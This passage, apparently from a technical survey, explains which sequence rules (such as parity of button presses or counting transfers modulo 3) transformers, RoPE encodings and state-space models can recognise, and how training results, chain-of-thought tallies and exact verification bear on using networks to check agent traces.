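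The bank's minimum rule for reviewing transfers can fall on either side of this boundary, depending on what else the trace contains. If the trace contains only transfers, modular predicates can express the rule. If the agent makes other calls between transfers, the step number no longer gives the number of transfers, and AC0 circuits cannot count the transfers modulo 3.

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for fixed-precision soft attention. RoPE, the encoding that most current language models use, rotates parts of each vector by angles proportional to the step number. If the rotations repeat, the transformer recognises exactly the tasks that LTL can express with "at some earlier step" and modular predicates. These include checking whether the number of steps is even, but not whether the number of presses is even. The result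 does not apply to the usual version of RoPE, because its rotations never repeat exactly.

### State-space models

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read a trace from left to right and carry a vector h along. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, describe each layer by the rule

`hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)`

Here xₜ is the layer's input at step t, the gate is a matrix and `inc` is a vector. What the model can recognise depends mainly on which gates it may use.

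In one common design, the gate depends on the input but must be diagonal, with no negative entries. At fixed precision, such models can recognise every star-free language, but they cannot track whether the number of presses is even or odd. Because the gate is diagonal, each entry of h changes independently of the others. On a run of presses, every step multiplies an entry by the same non-negative number and adds the same amount, so the entry can only move in one direction. It has finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing. The output then stops changing too, when it should keep alternating between "even" and "odd".

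Another design uses a gate that is the same at every step but need not be diagonal. It can swap two entries of h at each step to track whether the step number is even or odd. It cannot swap them only when the robot presses the button, because the gate does not depend on the input.

A gate without either restriction can do that, and so can reproduce the two-state machine that checks for an even number of presses. Models with arbitrary gates recognise every regular language. A diagonal gate would also be enough if it could have negative entries, since the model could multiply one entry of its state by −1 at each press and by 1 otherwise.

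The table compares the models at fixed precision.

| Model | Switch rooms at every step | Even number of steps | Even number of presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hard attention, no positions | yes | no | no |
| Transformer, soft attention, no positions | no | no | no |
| Transformer, soft attention, periodic positions | yes | yes | no |
| State-space model, non-negative diagonal gates | yes | no | no |
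| State-space model, diagonal and constant gates in different layers | yes | yes | open |
| State-space model, arbitrary gates | yes | yes | yes |

Alsmann and colleagues think the answer in the open case is probably no, because they found no mechanism in these models that could count events modulo a number.

### What trained networks learn

A theorem about what a network can represent does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Researchers therefore train a network on short runs and test it on longer ones to see whether it has learned the rule or only a pattern that works on short runs.

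Li and Cotterell trained transformers on sequences of up to 40 steps and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. They compared the transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one step at a time and updates an internal state. The table gives the best accuracy from 15 training runs for each task.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The first step has a given label | 100% | 100% |
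| The last step has a given label | 64.8% | 100% |
| Switch rooms at every step | 87.7% | 100% |
| At most two tools out at once, all returned by the end | 83.4% | 100% |
| Even number of presses | 52.1% | 100% |

The transformers did little better than guessing on parity. They also failed on three tasks that LTL can express, as the theorem for soft attention predicts. The LSTM results show that the training data contained enough information to learn every task.

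Jerad and colleagues used the same lengths to test position encodings. With repeating rotations, transformers learned to recognise an even number of steps perfectly, up to length 500. Without position information, accuracy was 50%. The usual, non-repeating RoPE never generalised perfectly at any of the rotation settings tested, which spanned 24 orders of magnitude. A periodic version of an older encoding, which adds sine and cosine values to the vectors, also reached only 50%, even though suitable parameters provably exist.

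Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, base a different theory, with somewhat different predictions, on C-RASP, a language that can count past events without limit and compare the counts. C-RASP can express some tasks that no finite automaton can check, such as "more presses than other steps", but it cannot express parity or some star-free tasks. They trained transformers on runs of up to 50 steps and tested them on runs of up to 150. Performance on longer runs differed sharply between `(AB ∪ BBAA)*` and `(AB ∪ AABB)*`, although both are star-free and their automata look much alike.

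C-RASP can express `(AB)*`, but Li and Cotterell's result implies that the transformers it covers cannot recognise it. The length of the runs tested may explain part of this disagreement. Jerad and colleagues' best transformer without position information recognised `(AB)*` perfectly up to length 96 but made mistakes on longer runs. A transformer can therefore seem to have learned the task in one experiment and fail in another that uses longer runs.

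Trained transformers can also fail at a parity task that LTL can express. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tests a bounded version in which the number of `a`s must be even and at most 2k, for k from 2 to 64. This resembles the light-flipping task for a robot whose battery limits the number of presses. On longer inputs, transformers were at least 93.8% accurate on a family of counting tasks and at least 96.8% on a family of majority tasks, but did not generalise on bounded parity.

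One explanation is that parity is highly sensitive to its input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work, according to which a transformer can represent a highly sensitive function on long inputs only with very finely tuned parameters. Small changes to those parameters cause large errors, so ordinary training rarely finds the right values. This would also explain why soft-attention transformers don't learn parity in practice, although researchers have constructed some by hand that compute it.

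### Writing down a running tally

The results so far concern networks that answer immediately. A language model can also write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them before it answers. For parity, it can write "odd" or "even" after each step of the trace. Each new entry then depends only on the previous entry and the next step, so the written text serves as the toggle bit.

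Amiri and colleagues prove that this tally cannot be much shorter. For a transformer with hard attention, a regular language either is in AC0 and needs no intermediate steps, or needs a number of steps that grows at least linearly with input length. This holds whatever position information the transformer gets.

The proof resembles the one for circuits. Fixing a fraction of the input can make every vector in the network depend on only a few of the remaining inputs. Fixing a few more determines the first written symbol, a few more the second, and so on. If the number of written symbols grows more slowly than the input, the answer is determined while many inputs are still free, so the network cannot compute parity, which depends on every input.

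Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on runs of up to 500 steps. The networks succeeded whether they wrote the full tally or only about every third entry. Writing meaningless dots instead helped far less, even with many more dots than input steps. So the content of the intermediate text matters as well as the extra computation. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote reasoning that grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

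Writing out intermediate steps also makes parity easier to learn. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, learns to solve parity if the training data include the correct intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without them.

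*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises how generating different amounts of text extends what a transformer can compute. A soft-attention transformer with fixed precision remains within AC0 when the number of steps is logarithmic in the input length, so it still cannot compute parity. With polynomially many steps and logarithmically growing precision, a transformer whose attention averages over the top-scoring positions can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, which include checking any regular task.

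Amiri and colleagues prove their lower bound for hard attention on worst-case inputs. They leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn a much shorter method.

### Using a network as a checker

A transformer that answers immediately is a poor choice for checking a rule that counts events modulo a number. It may also fail on star-free rules when traces are longer than those in its training data. If the rule is already available as an automaton, running it takes less compute and gives the right answer at every length.

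Tests cannot fully establish that a transformer checks traces correctly. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for hard-attention transformers, deciding whether a network accepts at least one trace is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two networks accept the same traces. The length of the shortest trace a network accepts can be doubly exponential in the network's size. A transformer could therefore be correct on every trace short enough to test and still be wrong on a longer one.

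Deployed language models can write a tally, or write a short program and run it. The theorems about immediate answers cover neither case, so they do not show that these models are unable to follow or check parity rules.

A written tally still has to be accurate at every step. Suppose a model misjudges whether a step is a press with probability ε, independently at each step. After N steps, the tally has the right parity with probability

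`(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᴺ) / 2`

If a model has a 1% chance of misclassifying each step, independently of the others, the parity it tracks has only about a 57% chance of being correct after 100 steps. If the trace is a structured log of tool calls, a program can identify each transfer by the name of the call, so the model only has to recognise that the rule requires a count and write the program correctly.
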